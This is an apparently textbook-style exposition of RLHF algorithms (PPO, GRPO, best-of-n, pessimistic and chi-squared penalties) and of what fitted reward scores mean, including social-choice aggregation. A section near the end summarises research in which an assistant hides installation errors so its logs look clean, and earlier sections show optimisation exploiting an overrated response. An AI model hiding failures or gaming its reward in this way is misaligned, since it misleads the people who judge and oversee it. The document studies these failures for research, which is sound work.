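REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, draws a response, scores it, and multiplies the score by the direction in parameter space that makes the response more likely. *Reinforcement Learning*, another chapter of Lambert's book on RLHF, presents the later algorithms as variations on this product. They differ mainly in which number multiplies the direction and how they keep the updates stable.

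The raw score is a poor choice for that number because its arbitrary level, which does not affect π*, can make the noise in the gradient estimate far larger than the gradient itself. Subtracting a baseline from the score can greatly reduce this noise, and the result is called the advantage. Because the probabilities sum to 1, ∇log π averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the sampled response leaves the average gradient unchanged. Suppose A, B and C each have their own logit, the number that the network converts into a probability. At the reference policy, the derivative of the average score with respect to C's logit is 0.15. A single-sample estimate of this derivative has a standard deviation of 15.6 with scores of (50, 51, 52) and 0.55 with scores of (0, 1, 2). After subtracting the average score, the standard deviation is 0.40 in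 both cases.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, estimates an advantage for every token. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The policy first generates a batch of responses. Each token then receives a reward of −β · log(π/π_ref), computed from the two policies' probabilities for that token, and the last token also receives r(x,y). Over a whole response, the token penalties add up to β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), whose average is the KL term of the objective.

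A second trained network, the value network, predicts from the text so far how much reward is still to come. A token's advantage measures how much better the outcome was than the network predicted. A setting λ between 0 and 1 controls how far past the token the calculation extends. At λ = 0 it uses only the immediate reward and the change in the prediction from one token to the next, so the result has little noise but is biased by the value network's errors. At λ = 1 it uses all the rewards that followed, which removes this bias but adds noise.

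PPO takes several training steps on each batch, so by the later steps the policy no longer matches the one that generated the responses. Let ρ be the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability at the time of sampling, and A its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ)·A )

where clip(ρ) confines the ratio to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Once the probability of a token with a positive advantage has risen by 20%, raising it further earns nothing. Clipping limits the change in one batch but not the total, since ten increases of 20% multiply a probability by about 6. Only the KL penalty ties the policy to its original starting point.

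PPO is resource-intensive because it keeps four networks in use: the policy, the value network, the reward model and the reference policy. Shen and colleagues write that the value network has to match the policy in capacity, which roughly doubles the memory and computing needed, and that the value network's predictions become unreliable when rewards are sparse.

Two common alternatives drop the value network and compare several responses to the same prompt. The leave-one-out version of REINFORCE, which *Back to Basics* (2024) applies to human feedback, draws k responses and uses the average score of the other k − 1 as the baseline for each. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) subtracts the average of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with checkable rewards, made GRPO widely known. If a policy happens to give A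 twice, B once and C once, the two methods assign these advantages:

| Response | Score | Leave-one-out advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.00 | −0.90 |
| A | 0 | −1.00 | −0.90 |
| B | 1 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| C | 2 | 1.67 | 1.51 |

Multiplying the reward model's scores by ten would multiply the leave-one-out advantages by ten but leave the GRPO advantages unchanged. Under GRPO, then, rescaling r no longer acts like changing β. Measured in units of r, the penalty weight becomes β times the spread of the scores in the group, so it is weakest on the prompts where the scores are closest together. If four equally good responses score 0, 0, 0.01 and 0.02 because of small errors in the reward model, GRPO gives them the same advantages as in the table and trains on the errors as strongly as on real differences. Shen and colleagues trace several of GRPO's statistical biases to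 this division by the spread.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that PPO-style methods and GRPO optimise approximations of the objective J. The closed form describes the target of training, and a finite training run may stop well short of it.

### Selecting the best samples

Best-of-n sampling needs no gradients. Let F(y) be the probability that a response drawn from the reference policy scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Beirami and colleagues show that if no two responses have the same score, best-of-n returns y with probability F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ. With n = 4, it returns A, B and C with probabilities 0.13, 0.53 and 0.34. The average score is 1.21 and the divergence is 0.52 nats, within the upper bound log n − (n−1)/n, which is 0.64 here. The best possible policy at the same divergence would average only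 slightly more, about 1.26.

The formula depends only on the order of the scores. Beirami and colleagues also prove that the reward model scores a best-of-n response above a fresh response from the reference policy at most n/(n+1) of the time. This limit is 80% for n = 4 and 94% for n = 16.

The drawback is that the policy must generate n responses to every user's question. Developers can instead generate the n responses during training, select the best one for each training prompt, and fine-tune the policy on the selected responses with the ordinary next-token objective. This method is often called rejection sampling, and Meta used it for Llama 2. It relies only on how the reward model ranks responses to the same prompt. But keeping the top tenth of all responses, across all prompts, could favour prompts whose scores happen to have a high offset.

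| Method | What it uses from r | Effect of doubling r |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, leave-one-out REINFORCE | Differences between responses to a prompt | Same target as halving β |
| GRPO | Differences relative to the spread of the group | None |
| Best-of-n, fine-tuning on the best response to each prompt | Order of responses to a prompt | None |
| Fine-tuning on the top responses across all prompts | Order across prompts, and so the level too | None |

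### One rare response with a mistaken score

All of these methods treat the fitted scores as correct. Suppose the reference policy can also give a response D with probability 0.001, slightly reducing the other three probabilities. D is as bad as A, so its true score is 0, but the reward model scores it 10. At β = 1, D's weight is 0.001 × e¹⁰ ≈ 22, while the weights of A, B and C add up to about 2.15. The optimal policy therefore gives D about 91% of the time. Moving from the reference policy to the optimal one raises the average fitted score from 0.51 to 9.2 but lowers the average true score from 0.50 to 0.09.

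The KL penalty does not prevent this because it grows only with the logarithm of the change in probability. The optimal policy makes D 911 times as likely as before, so each D response incurs a penalty of log 911 ≈ 6.8 but receives a score of 10. As a rough rule, a response with original probability p starts to dominate the policy's output once its mistaken score exceeds β · log(1/p). Raising β to 2 reduces D's share to about 10%, but it also halves the gain from the correct scores, as the table above shows.

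Best-of-n, by contrast, can return D only if D is among the n draws, which happens 0.4% of the time for n = 4, 1.6% for n = 16 and 63% for n = 1,000. However, a mistaken score of 3 does as much harm as a score of 10, because either score ranks D first. Under the KL-regularised objective at β = 1, a score of 3 would give D a share of less than 1%.

Gradient training also can't reinforce D until it samples it, which would take about 1,000 draws for this prompt, so a short run could easily miss it. But a language model has an enormous number of rare responses, and many of them may be scored too high. Since the policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, a trick that earns a high score on one prompt can also spread to others.

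### Coverage and the gap between error and regret

An ordinary test of the reward model would probably not reveal the mistake. If both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, D appears in about 0.2% of pairs, so there is a 55% chance that it is absent from 300 random pairs. Even if the reward model ranked D wrongly every time, its accuracy on test pairs would fall by at most 0.2 percentage points. The cause is the shift in inputs that Ziegler and colleagues warned about, which *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) expresses as the exponential reweighting in the formula for π*. The same difficulty arises whenever a system learns from a fixed dataset. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) identifies limited coverage and the mismatch between the data and the target policy as fundamental obstacles.

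Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure coverage with the coefficient

C(π) = E_{y∼π}[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

C(π) equals 1 for the reference policy and grows as π concentrates on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. Let ε² be the mean squared error of the fitted score over the reference policy's responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average absolute error over π's responses is at most √(C(π)·ε²).

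In the example, ε² is 0.001 × 10² = 0.1, and the average size of the error over the reference policy's responses is 0.01. The optimised policy has a coverage coefficient of about 830, so the bound on its average error is √83 ≈ 9.1. Its actual average error is also 9.1, because all of the error lies in D.

The same quantity limits what any method can achieve. Regret is the amount by which a policy's true average score falls short of a good comparison policy's. Huang and colleagues prove that for any way of choosing responses with an imperfect reward model, and any feasible coverage coefficient C of 16 or more, there are cases in which the regret is at least ¼·√(C·ε²), where ε is the reward model's root mean square error. With true scores between 0 and 1, an error of 0.01 and a coefficient of 10,000, this bound is 0.25. A low average error therefore does not guarantee a low regret, however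 much computing the developer uses.

This worst-case result shows that a reward model can do well on average and still make harmful errors, but not that this usually happens. Many errors would cancel out if they were unrelated to the policy's choices. But optimisation favours high-scoring responses, and responses that the reward model overrates are more likely to score highly.

For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret with two terms. One shrinks in proportion to C/n, because more draws are more likely to include a good response. The other grows as √(n·ε²), because more draws also reach more of the rare responses whose scores are wrong. Regret does grow this way in some cases, so a larger n can make the returned response worse. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, they found that accuracy with one public reward model rose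 at first and then declined as n increased.

### Pessimistic scores

A natural remedy is to distrust scores that the data barely support. Zhu and colleagues, who assume that the true score is linear in known features, build this into the choice of policy. They start from the maximum-likelihood estimate and collect all parameter values that remain plausible given the labels. For each policy, they find the lowest average score that any of these parameter values would assign to it, and they choose the policy for which this lowest score is highest. The calculation amounts to

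pessimistic value = estimated value − width · ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ̄ − v)‖

where φ̄ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, Σ describes the feature differences in the labelled pairs, and the width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of labels n grows. The vector v is a point of comparison, needed because the labels determine only differences.

In the example, scores can be measured relative to A. C's estimated lead over A from the 300 comparisons is 2, with a margin of about 0.4 (two standard errors), so its pessimistic lead is about 1.6. The pessimistic rule selects C over D because no comparison included D, so the labels set no lower limit on D's score.

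This method needs the data to cover the best policy well, but not every possible response. Zhu and colleagues construct a case where the plain estimate fails at every n. The pessimistic policy's shortfall in that case shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

For a neural network, nobody has a simple way to list all the plausible parameter values. Zhu and colleagues suggest InstructGPT's penalty for moving away from the reference policy as a practical substitute, since it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. The example with D shows that this substitute can be weak, because the KL penalty depends on how rare a response was under the reference policy and not on how uncertain the reward model is about it. Huang and colleagues cite a proof that a KL-regularised policy can miss the best achievable guarantee whatever the value of β.

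They use a different penalty, the chi-squared divergence, which equals (C(π) − 1)/2 and so penalises poor coverage directly. Its optimal policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · max(0, (r(x,y) − λ)/β)

where λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The score now enters linearly instead of exponentially. At β = 1 the four responses get probabilities of 0.29, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.01. The shares of A, B and C are not far from those under the KL penalty before D was added, but D gets 1% instead of 91%, and the average true score is 0.94 instead of 0.09.

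This protection also limits responses that deserve their high scores, because the formula treats mistaken and correct scores alike. If D really deserved a 10, the chi-squared penalty would still hold it to 1%. Huang and colleagues apply the method by sampling responses from the reference policy and accepting each with a probability based on the formula. On GSM8K, the method avoided the decline they saw with best-of-n as the number of samples grew.

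### Labelling the new policy's responses

Pessimism limits the damage from missing data, and new labels can supply that data. However, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that collecting more comparisons of the supervised model's responses may not be enough. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model converges on the best fit to people's judgements of those responses. If the network cannot reproduce people's judgements exactly everywhere, that fit is a compromise, and it is generally not the best one for the responses the policy gives now. After the first update, training therefore optimises a slightly wrong reward, and more labels of the old responses do not correct it.

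The direct solution is to repeat the labelling and fitting with pairs drawn from the current policy. This works quickly in the example because the optimised policy gives D 91% of the time, so about 16 in every 100 new pairs compare D with another response. Collecting 16 such pairs from the reference policy would have taken about 8,000 comparisons. Once judges have rejected D in most of these pairs, its fitted score falls towards 0, and at a score of 0 the optimal policy would give D less than 0.1% of the time. In effect, optimisation has found the reward model's most harmful mistake, and the new labels help correct it. One round is seldom enough, however, because further optimisation can find another overrated response.

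Ackermann and colleagues note that fresh comparisons are slow and costly, and propose reweighting the old ones instead. They multiply the loss on each pair by

π(y_w|x)·π(y_l|x) / ( π_ref(y_w|x)·π_ref(y_l|x) )

which makes the old dataset imitate one drawn from the current policy. Here π_ref is the supervised model that produced the old pairs. They refit the reward model in this way after a set number of policy updates, and report better final policies than standard PPO and DPO on a summarisation task and a chatbot task.

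However, reweighting cannot supply missing information. If no judge has compared D with anything, there is no pair to reweight. Even if there is a pair of C and D, it would get a weight of about 280 in the example, so a single mislabelled pair could dominate the fit. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove also grows with the largest weight.

New labels also correct a score only if the judges can see that it is wrong. If D is a fluent answer with an error that judges overlook, they will prefer it to C, and the refitted reward model will still score D highly.

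## What the score means when one person judges

When judges overlook the error in response D, its high score is far too high if r stands for the quality of the answer, but correct if r stands for what the judge would choose. The fitting procedure uses only the choices, so it cannot show which meaning is right. Researchers have variously interpreted the score as the value the judge places on a response, how far the response falls short of the best one available, its apparent quality, or only a prediction of the judge's choice. Disagreement between judges raises further problems, so this section assumes that one person with stable standards supplies every label.

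### Consistency read as strength

Most accounts treat r as the judge's utility, a number for how much the judge values each response. A difference in score then expresses the strength of a preference. But the judge only picked winners, and the fit infers strength from how consistently the judge picked them. This works if the noise in the judge's perception has the same width for every pair, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. If the width s varies from pair to pair, the fitted difference is

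Δ = (u(y) − u(y')) / s

where u is the judge's actual utility. Judges make few errors about an obvious difference, so s is small and the fitted difference is large, however little the judge cares about it.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two pairs of responses. The first two responses differ only by an obvious spelling error. In the second pair, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. A judge would choose the better response nearly every time in both cases, so the fitted model would treat the two improvements as equally important.

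The distortion is worse when the important difference is also hard to see. Suppose a judge picks the correctly spelled response 99 times in 100, but picks the response with the right drug dose only 60 times in 100, because the judge lacks the knowledge to check a dose. The last column of the table shows what the optimal policy does at β = 1 if the reference policy makes each mistake half the time.

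| Mistake | Judge picks the better response | Fitted score gap | Mistake rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling slip | 99% | log(99/1) ≈ 4.6 | 1% |
| Wrong dose | 60% | log(60/40) ≈ 0.4 | 40% |

The judge may care a hundred times more about a wrong dose than a spelling slip, but the score gap for the dose is about an eleventh as large as the gap for spelling. Training almost eliminates the spelling slips but leaves most of the wrong doses.

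The better response scores higher on both prompts, so best-of-n sampling on either prompt alone would still favour it. The sizes of the gaps matter when improving one response makes another worse. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples while training a model with DPO. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than at the start.

They also prove that no algorithm can always find the judge's favourite model from a record of which responses won. In their example, one model avoids a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100 to the judge. A rival has better spelling and style on two other prompts, worth 0.2 each. The rival wins two comparisons out of three, though the judge would much rather have the first model. The theorem assumes that each label correctly identifies the better response. If judges erred exactly as Bradley-Terry describes, with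 equal noise everywhere, their error rates would reveal how strongly they preferred one response to another. The dispute is therefore about whether the noise is equal, and the drug dose is a reason to doubt that it is.

### Asking how strong a preference is

Whitfill and Slocum propose measuring the strength of a preference in money. Five labellers looked at more than 25,000 pairs of responses and stated how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, though nobody paid. For a request to list common data structures, a labeller valued replacing a response that read only "#NAME?" with a full answer at 6.34. For two accurate descriptions of the nuclear family, the figure was 0.13. Labellers reported that naming an amount made each judgement take 6–10% longer. The reward model then learns to match its score differences to these amounts.

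On held-out pairs, scores trained on the amounts predicted those amounts with 56% less squared error than scores trained on choices alone. This suggests that the amounts contain information that choices lack, but the test favours training on the same kind of label, and choices cannot fix a scale in money. The researchers also argue that the amounts contradict Bradley-Terry, because the distribution of amounts has a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic curve. This is weak evidence, since Bradley-Terry's logistic curve describes the noise in repeated judgements of one pair, and the model allows any spread of strengths across different pairs.

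Labelling also produces indirect signs of how strong a preference is, such as the time a judge takes. People often decide faster when their preference is strong, but some judges are faster than others. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore ranks comparisons by speed only within a group, such as one judge's comparisons, and trains the reward model to give quicker decisions larger score differences. With simulated judges, the method matched Bradley-Terry's results using 61–83% of the data, and a control with shuffled response times showed that the gain came from the times.

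In the simulations, however, response times were set to depend on differences in utility. A real judge may spot a spelling mistake at once and puzzle over a drug dose. In that case speed, like consistency, measures how obvious the difference is. Kaufmann and colleagues' language-model experiments have the same weakness, because they used agreement between annotators to indicate the strength of a preference.

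Chittepu and colleagues suggest asking which of two preferences is stronger. This addresses importance directly. The idea comes from MACBETH, a 1994 decision-analysis method that builds a numerical scale from such comparisons. But AI systems supplied all the labels in Chittepu and colleagues' experiments, so the results do not show how well people can make these judgements.

Comparisons can also reveal strength of preference when people judge decisions instead of outcomes. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between a gamble that wins a prize or loses 10 with equal probability and a safe option that yields nothing. A judge who compares outcomes without error prefers the prize to nothing and nothing to the loss, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10, so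 a judge who compares the decisions chooses the safe option when the prize is 9 and the gamble when it is 11.

### Shortfall from the best choice

Knox and colleagues argue that people usually judge decisions when they watch behaviour. In robotics and games, judges compare short stretches of activity called segments. The standard model assumes that they prefer the segment with more total reward. Suppose one segment shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before it hits, while another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first segment has the higher total because only the second includes any damage, but most people would say that the second driver did better.

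Their alternative is regret, the amount of reward that a segment gives up compared with the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V*(start) − ( reward during the segment + V*(end) )

where V* is the total reward still obtainable from a given position by acting optimally. Take a game in which every step towards a goal or away from it costs 1. Two steps in either direction earn −2, so total reward does not distinguish them. Two steps towards the goal have a regret of 0. Two steps away have a regret of 4, because the player has wasted two steps and needs two more to return.

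The researchers tested this on people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Subjects learned a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid, in which reaching the destination earned 50, hitting a sheep lost 50 and each move cost 1 or 2 depending on the road, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The instructions presented these rewards as dollars. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers discarded data from people who had misunderstood the task, including anyone who preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

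Because the researchers had set the rewards themselves, they could calculate each segment's total reward and regret and check which predicted the choices better. On held-out preferences, the average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the choice the subject actually made. Even regret reduced the loss from guessing by less than a fifth. When preferences were scarce, reward functions learned under the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned under the total-reward model. With larger datasets, both models led to near-optimal driving.

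The fitted score depends on the labelling procedure as well as on the person, because the way researchers ask for a judgement affects which rule people follow. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, randomly assigned people to different versions of the delivery game. Showing people each segment's total reward moved their choices towards that rule, and showing them its regret moved their choices towards regret. Teaching people to calculate either quantity had the same effect. When they then moved to a new game, the training in total reward carried over but the training in regret did not, possibly because the calculation had tired them. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects in only some settings.

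### One reply and a whole conversation

For a single reply, the fit is the same whether it uses utility or regret. Both responses answer the same prompt and end the task, so the regret of y is the best available score minus r(x,y). That best score is the same for both responses, so it cancels when one regret is subtracted from the other.

A judge who scores each turn of a conversation by itself can prefer a different reply from a judge who considers regret, because a reply can be valuable for what it leads to. Suppose a user asks an ambiguous question. Guessing what the user means ends the conversation with an answer worth 5 points on average. Asking for clarification loses 1 point for the delay but allows an answer worth 10. The judge who considers regret prefers asking, because the total is 9, while the judge who scores each turn by itself prefers the guess, because the clarifying question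 alone scores −1.

The negative of regret is the optimal advantage, which compares a response with the best one available, assuming every later turn goes as well as possible. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, ask what happens when developers fit a function to regret-based choices and then use it as a reward. The quantities in the example are as follows.

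| Response | Reward for the turn | Optimal advantage | A possible fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First turn: guess | 5 | −4 | −2 |
| First turn: ask for clarification | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Second turn: answer | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Second turn: ask a needless question | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The sum of exact advantages over a conversation is highest for the policy that always picks the best response, because that response has an advantage of 0 at each turn and every other response has less. But choices between responses to the same conversation determine only the differences between scores within a turn, so the fitted scores could all be 2 too high, as in the last column. A policy that takes the highest-scoring response at each turn still asks once and then answers, but one that maximises the total score never answers, because each needless question adds another point.

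The 2023 paper tested this effect on small grid games with simulated preferences. In 1,080 runs, maximising the total and picking the best immediate score gave different results 75 times. In 73 of these cases, the better method was the one predicted by the paper's hypothesis about whether the errors would make the agent seek or avoid the end of the game.

Knox and colleagues use the distinction to explain why developers trained ChatGPT and similar systems to maximise the score of each reply separately, ignoring later turns. This would be short-sighted if the score were a reward for one turn, but it is correct if the score is an optimal advantage, which already includes the later consequences. The explanation is not evidence that people judge dialogue this way, since the human subjects were watching a delivery van. Developers who train over whole conversations would still have to know which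 kind of quantity they had fitted before adding it up.

### Scoring what the judge can see

Utility and regret both presuppose that the judge knows what happened. Users who rate a chatbot's answer have often not seen the web pages it drew on, and someone reviewing an automated task may see only a log. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a judge who observes o, considers the possible facts s behind it and compares responses by

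perceived value of o = Σ_s B(s|o) · u(s)

where B(s|o) is the probability that the judge gives to s after seeing o. Standard fitting recovers this perceived value, up to a constant, if the same facts always produce the same observation.

In one of their examples, an assistant tries to install software and can hide any error messages. Suppose the judge values an untouched system at 0, a failure with a visible error message at −3 and a hidden failure at −5. A log without an error message could mean that the assistant never tried the installation or that it hid a failure. A judge who thinks the probability of a hidden failure is 0.2 values this log at −1 and prefers it to the one with the visible error. The reward model then scores a hidden failure at −1, so training encourages hiding. If the judge thought the probability was above 0.6, the visible error would score higher.

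The judge's belief may also become outdated. As the policy learns to hide failures, a clean log becomes weaker evidence of success, but labels collected earlier still reflect the judge's old trust in clean logs. Lang and colleagues note that the gap between perceived and true performance would vanish for an ideal reasoner who knew the exact policy, but no real judge knows it.

"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that if the policy that looks best to the judge is not actually the best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. In deceptive inflation, the policy looks better to the judge while increasing the judge's average overestimate. In overjustification, the policy reduces the judge's underestimates but lowers its own true value, for instance by printing a long log that the user does not want, to prove that an installation succeeded. The paper's definition of deception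 requires false beliefs and a benefit from them, but no intention. The proof assumes deterministic observations and a judge who follows the formula, and it does not show how common either fault is.

If developers knew what the judge believed, they could try to work back from perceived value to actual value. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where standard training had chosen the wrong action. Accounting for the judge's belief led to the right action in three, one of them by luck. A difficulty remains because some facts never affect what the judge sees. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, so no number of comparisons can show how much the judge minds the messages being off. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proves that developers can do without exact knowledge of the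 judge's belief if they have a complete model of belief that covers the true one. It also sketches how they might build such a model from large pretrained models.

Asking the judge how much they would pay for the better answer would not help here either, because a judge who cannot tell which drug dose is right has no basis for saying how much the right one is worth.

### A forecast, and the objection from values

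On the most cautious interpretation, r predicts which response this judge would pick under these instructions and with this interface. This involves no claim about utility, regret or belief, and developers can test it on new choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour a similar view, treating labels as survey measurements rather than observations of a stable inner preference. They cite findings that annotators sometimes override their own judgement when they think their answers will train a system.

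This interpretation also avoids a problem with the mathematical case for utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if those preferences satisfy certain axioms, such as completeness (the person can rank any two options) and transitivity (someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). Lambert writes in *Lecture 8* that RLHF meets essentially none of the conditions, because preferences drift, depend on framing and combine many considerations. A forecast only has to be accurate, so it doesn't depend on these axioms.

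A broader objection is that preferences are the wrong thing to learn. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which a bare ordering of two options leaves out. For example, a judge could prefer the Ramaphosa answer for different reasons, and those reasons can lead to different preferred responses to the next prompt. A model that has learned only the choice may therefore generalise in a way the judge would reject.

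Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that some values have no common scale. Someone may have to choose between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a prosperous one without political freedom. If the two were equally good, a slightly higher income in one would settle the choice, but it may not for a person who cannot weigh freedom against security. A numerical score cannot represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. They cite experiments in which people had such gaps in their preferences, and conclude that utility functions are at best approximations.

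Finally, a preference can be uninformed, harmful to the person who holds it or unfair to others, and a theory of how to satisfy preferences does not determine which ones should be satisfied. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align an AI system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant. The reliance on preferences that they criticise is widespread. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that most did not define values and used preferences as a stand-in.

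Defenders of reward models can accept much of this, because a predictor can be useful without being a theory of value. Readers of summaries routinely trade brevity against completeness, and a model that predicts their choices can select better summaries without explaining what makes them good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks where people are willing to put their values on one scale. They also acknowledge that reward functions are useful because they are compact, whereas a long list of comparisons gives little guidance in a new situation. The results on optimal advantage also show that a function can lead to good choices even when its users misunderstand what it measures.

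Developers can also change what they ask judges to assess. OpenAI gave InstructGPT's labellers pages of guidance on ranking responses as helpful, truthful and harmless, so their choices were partly judgements about a standard rather than just expressions of taste. Developers can use the same loss function to fit a reward model to either kind of label. To that extent, the objection is more about what developers ask judges, and what they claim about the answers, than about the fitting itself.

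But a score's accuracy in predicting a judge's choices is not enough reason to maximise it. When judges overlook the error in D, the score predicts their choices accurately even though D is a bad response. Developers need a separate argument that the judge's choices reflect something valuable, including when the judge compares the unusual responses that optimisation produces. Accuracy on held-out choices cannot provide that argument, because the same judge who missed the error in the training data also labels the test data.

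## What the score means when judges disagree

Suppose 60% of the labels on a pair favour one response and 40% favour the other. One judge who wavers could produce this split, but so could 60 people who firmly prefer one response and 40 who firmly prefer the other. The Bradley-Terry loss treats both cases as noise around a single true score. In the second case there is no noise. People disagree, and the response the majority prefers gets the higher fitted score. Preference datasets usually pool labels from many people, who often disagree.

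*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys work that studies this problem with social choice theory, the mathematics of combining individual preferences into a collective decision. On this view, fitting a reward model is a way of counting votes, and the question is which voting rule it follows.

### The Borda rule

Take a single prompt and assume ideal conditions. Developers know P(y ≻ z), the share of judges who prefer y to z, for every pair of responses. Each response has its own free score, and both members of each labelled pair come independently from one distribution D. The loss is then

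L(r) = −E_{y,z∼D}[ P(y ≻ z) · log σ( r(y) − r(z) ) ]

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each r(y) is zero, which gives

E_{z∼D}[ σ( r(y) − r(z) ) ] = E_{z∼D}[ P(y ≻ z) ]

The earlier fit to 300 comparisons stopped at the same condition, where predicted wins match actual wins. The right side is the Borda score of y, the probability that a judge prefers y to a randomly drawn rival. The left side equals f(r(y)), where f(t) = E_z[σ(t − r(z))]. Since f is the same for every response and increases with t, a response with a higher Borda score must also have a higher fitted score.

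Ernst Zermelo derived the matching condition in 1929 for ranking players in tournaments. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) restated the result for RLHF.

Suppose 60% of judges rank three new responses A > B > C, the other 40% rank them B > C > A, and nobody makes a mistake. If labelling covers all pairs equally, the results are as follows.

| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda score | Fitted score |
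|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

A beats each rival by a majority, so voting theorists call it the Condorcet winner. The reward model nevertheless scores B highest, and predicts that 58% of judges prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A. Policy training enlarges the effect. If the reference policy gives each response a third of the time, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives B about 95% of the time.

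Whether this is a mistake depends on what a collective choice should achieve. No judge ranks B last, but 40% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's rule as favouring broad acceptability over the support of a narrow majority. They also report the usual criticism, that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

The influence of C is harder to defend. Every judge ranks C below B, so C should not win, and without it A would beat B by 60 to 40. Adding C gives B a comparison that it always wins, while A beats C only 60% of the time. The choice between A and B therefore depends on which other responses happened to be in the dataset.

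### Majority votes and near-copies

Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. With a large enough panel, this turns every win rate above one half into 100%. The fitted ranking then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first.

Small panels give intermediate results. If three randomly chosen judges vote on each pair, a majority prefers A to B about 65% of the time. The Borda scores computed from these votes are 0.65 for A and 0.68 for B, so B still leads. With five judges, the scores are 0.68 for A and 0.66 for B, so A leads. A developer who chooses the panel size to fit a budget therefore also determines whether A or B scores higher, probably without knowing it.

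Duplicates can also change the ranking. Suppose the dataset also contains three near-copies of A, such as paraphrases, and judges split evenly between any two versions. Each version of A now has five rivals, and its Borda score is (3 × 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/5 = 0.54. B's score is (4 × 0.4 + 1)/5 = 0.52. A now ranks above B because B usually loses to the copies, even though no judge has changed their mind.

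Halpern and colleagues point out that language models routinely produce such near-copies, since much of their probability lies on a few answers in many wordings. Developers can merge exact duplicates, but paraphrases are harder to detect. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that the standard fit is not robust to near-copies, and they propose a weighted loss that is. Each response's weight is the share of the response space that lies closer to it than to any other candidate, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. In the example, the four versions of A would share the weight that A had alone, and B would lead again. When Procaccia and colleagues approximated both methods with neural networks, near-copies changed the output of the standard method significantly more than that of the weighted one.

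Computing the weights requires choosing a measure of distance between responses. A measure based on wording would treat two answers that differ only in a drug dose as copies.

### From an election to a trained network

The Borda theorem assumes conditions that no labelling project meets. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) describes how preference data differs from elections. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and theorists often assume that every voter ranks them all. In preference data, the possible responses are unlimited, each judge sees only a few of them, and the judges may not represent the users. A reward model's ranking therefore depends on how the network generalises as well as on how the loss combines the judges' choices.

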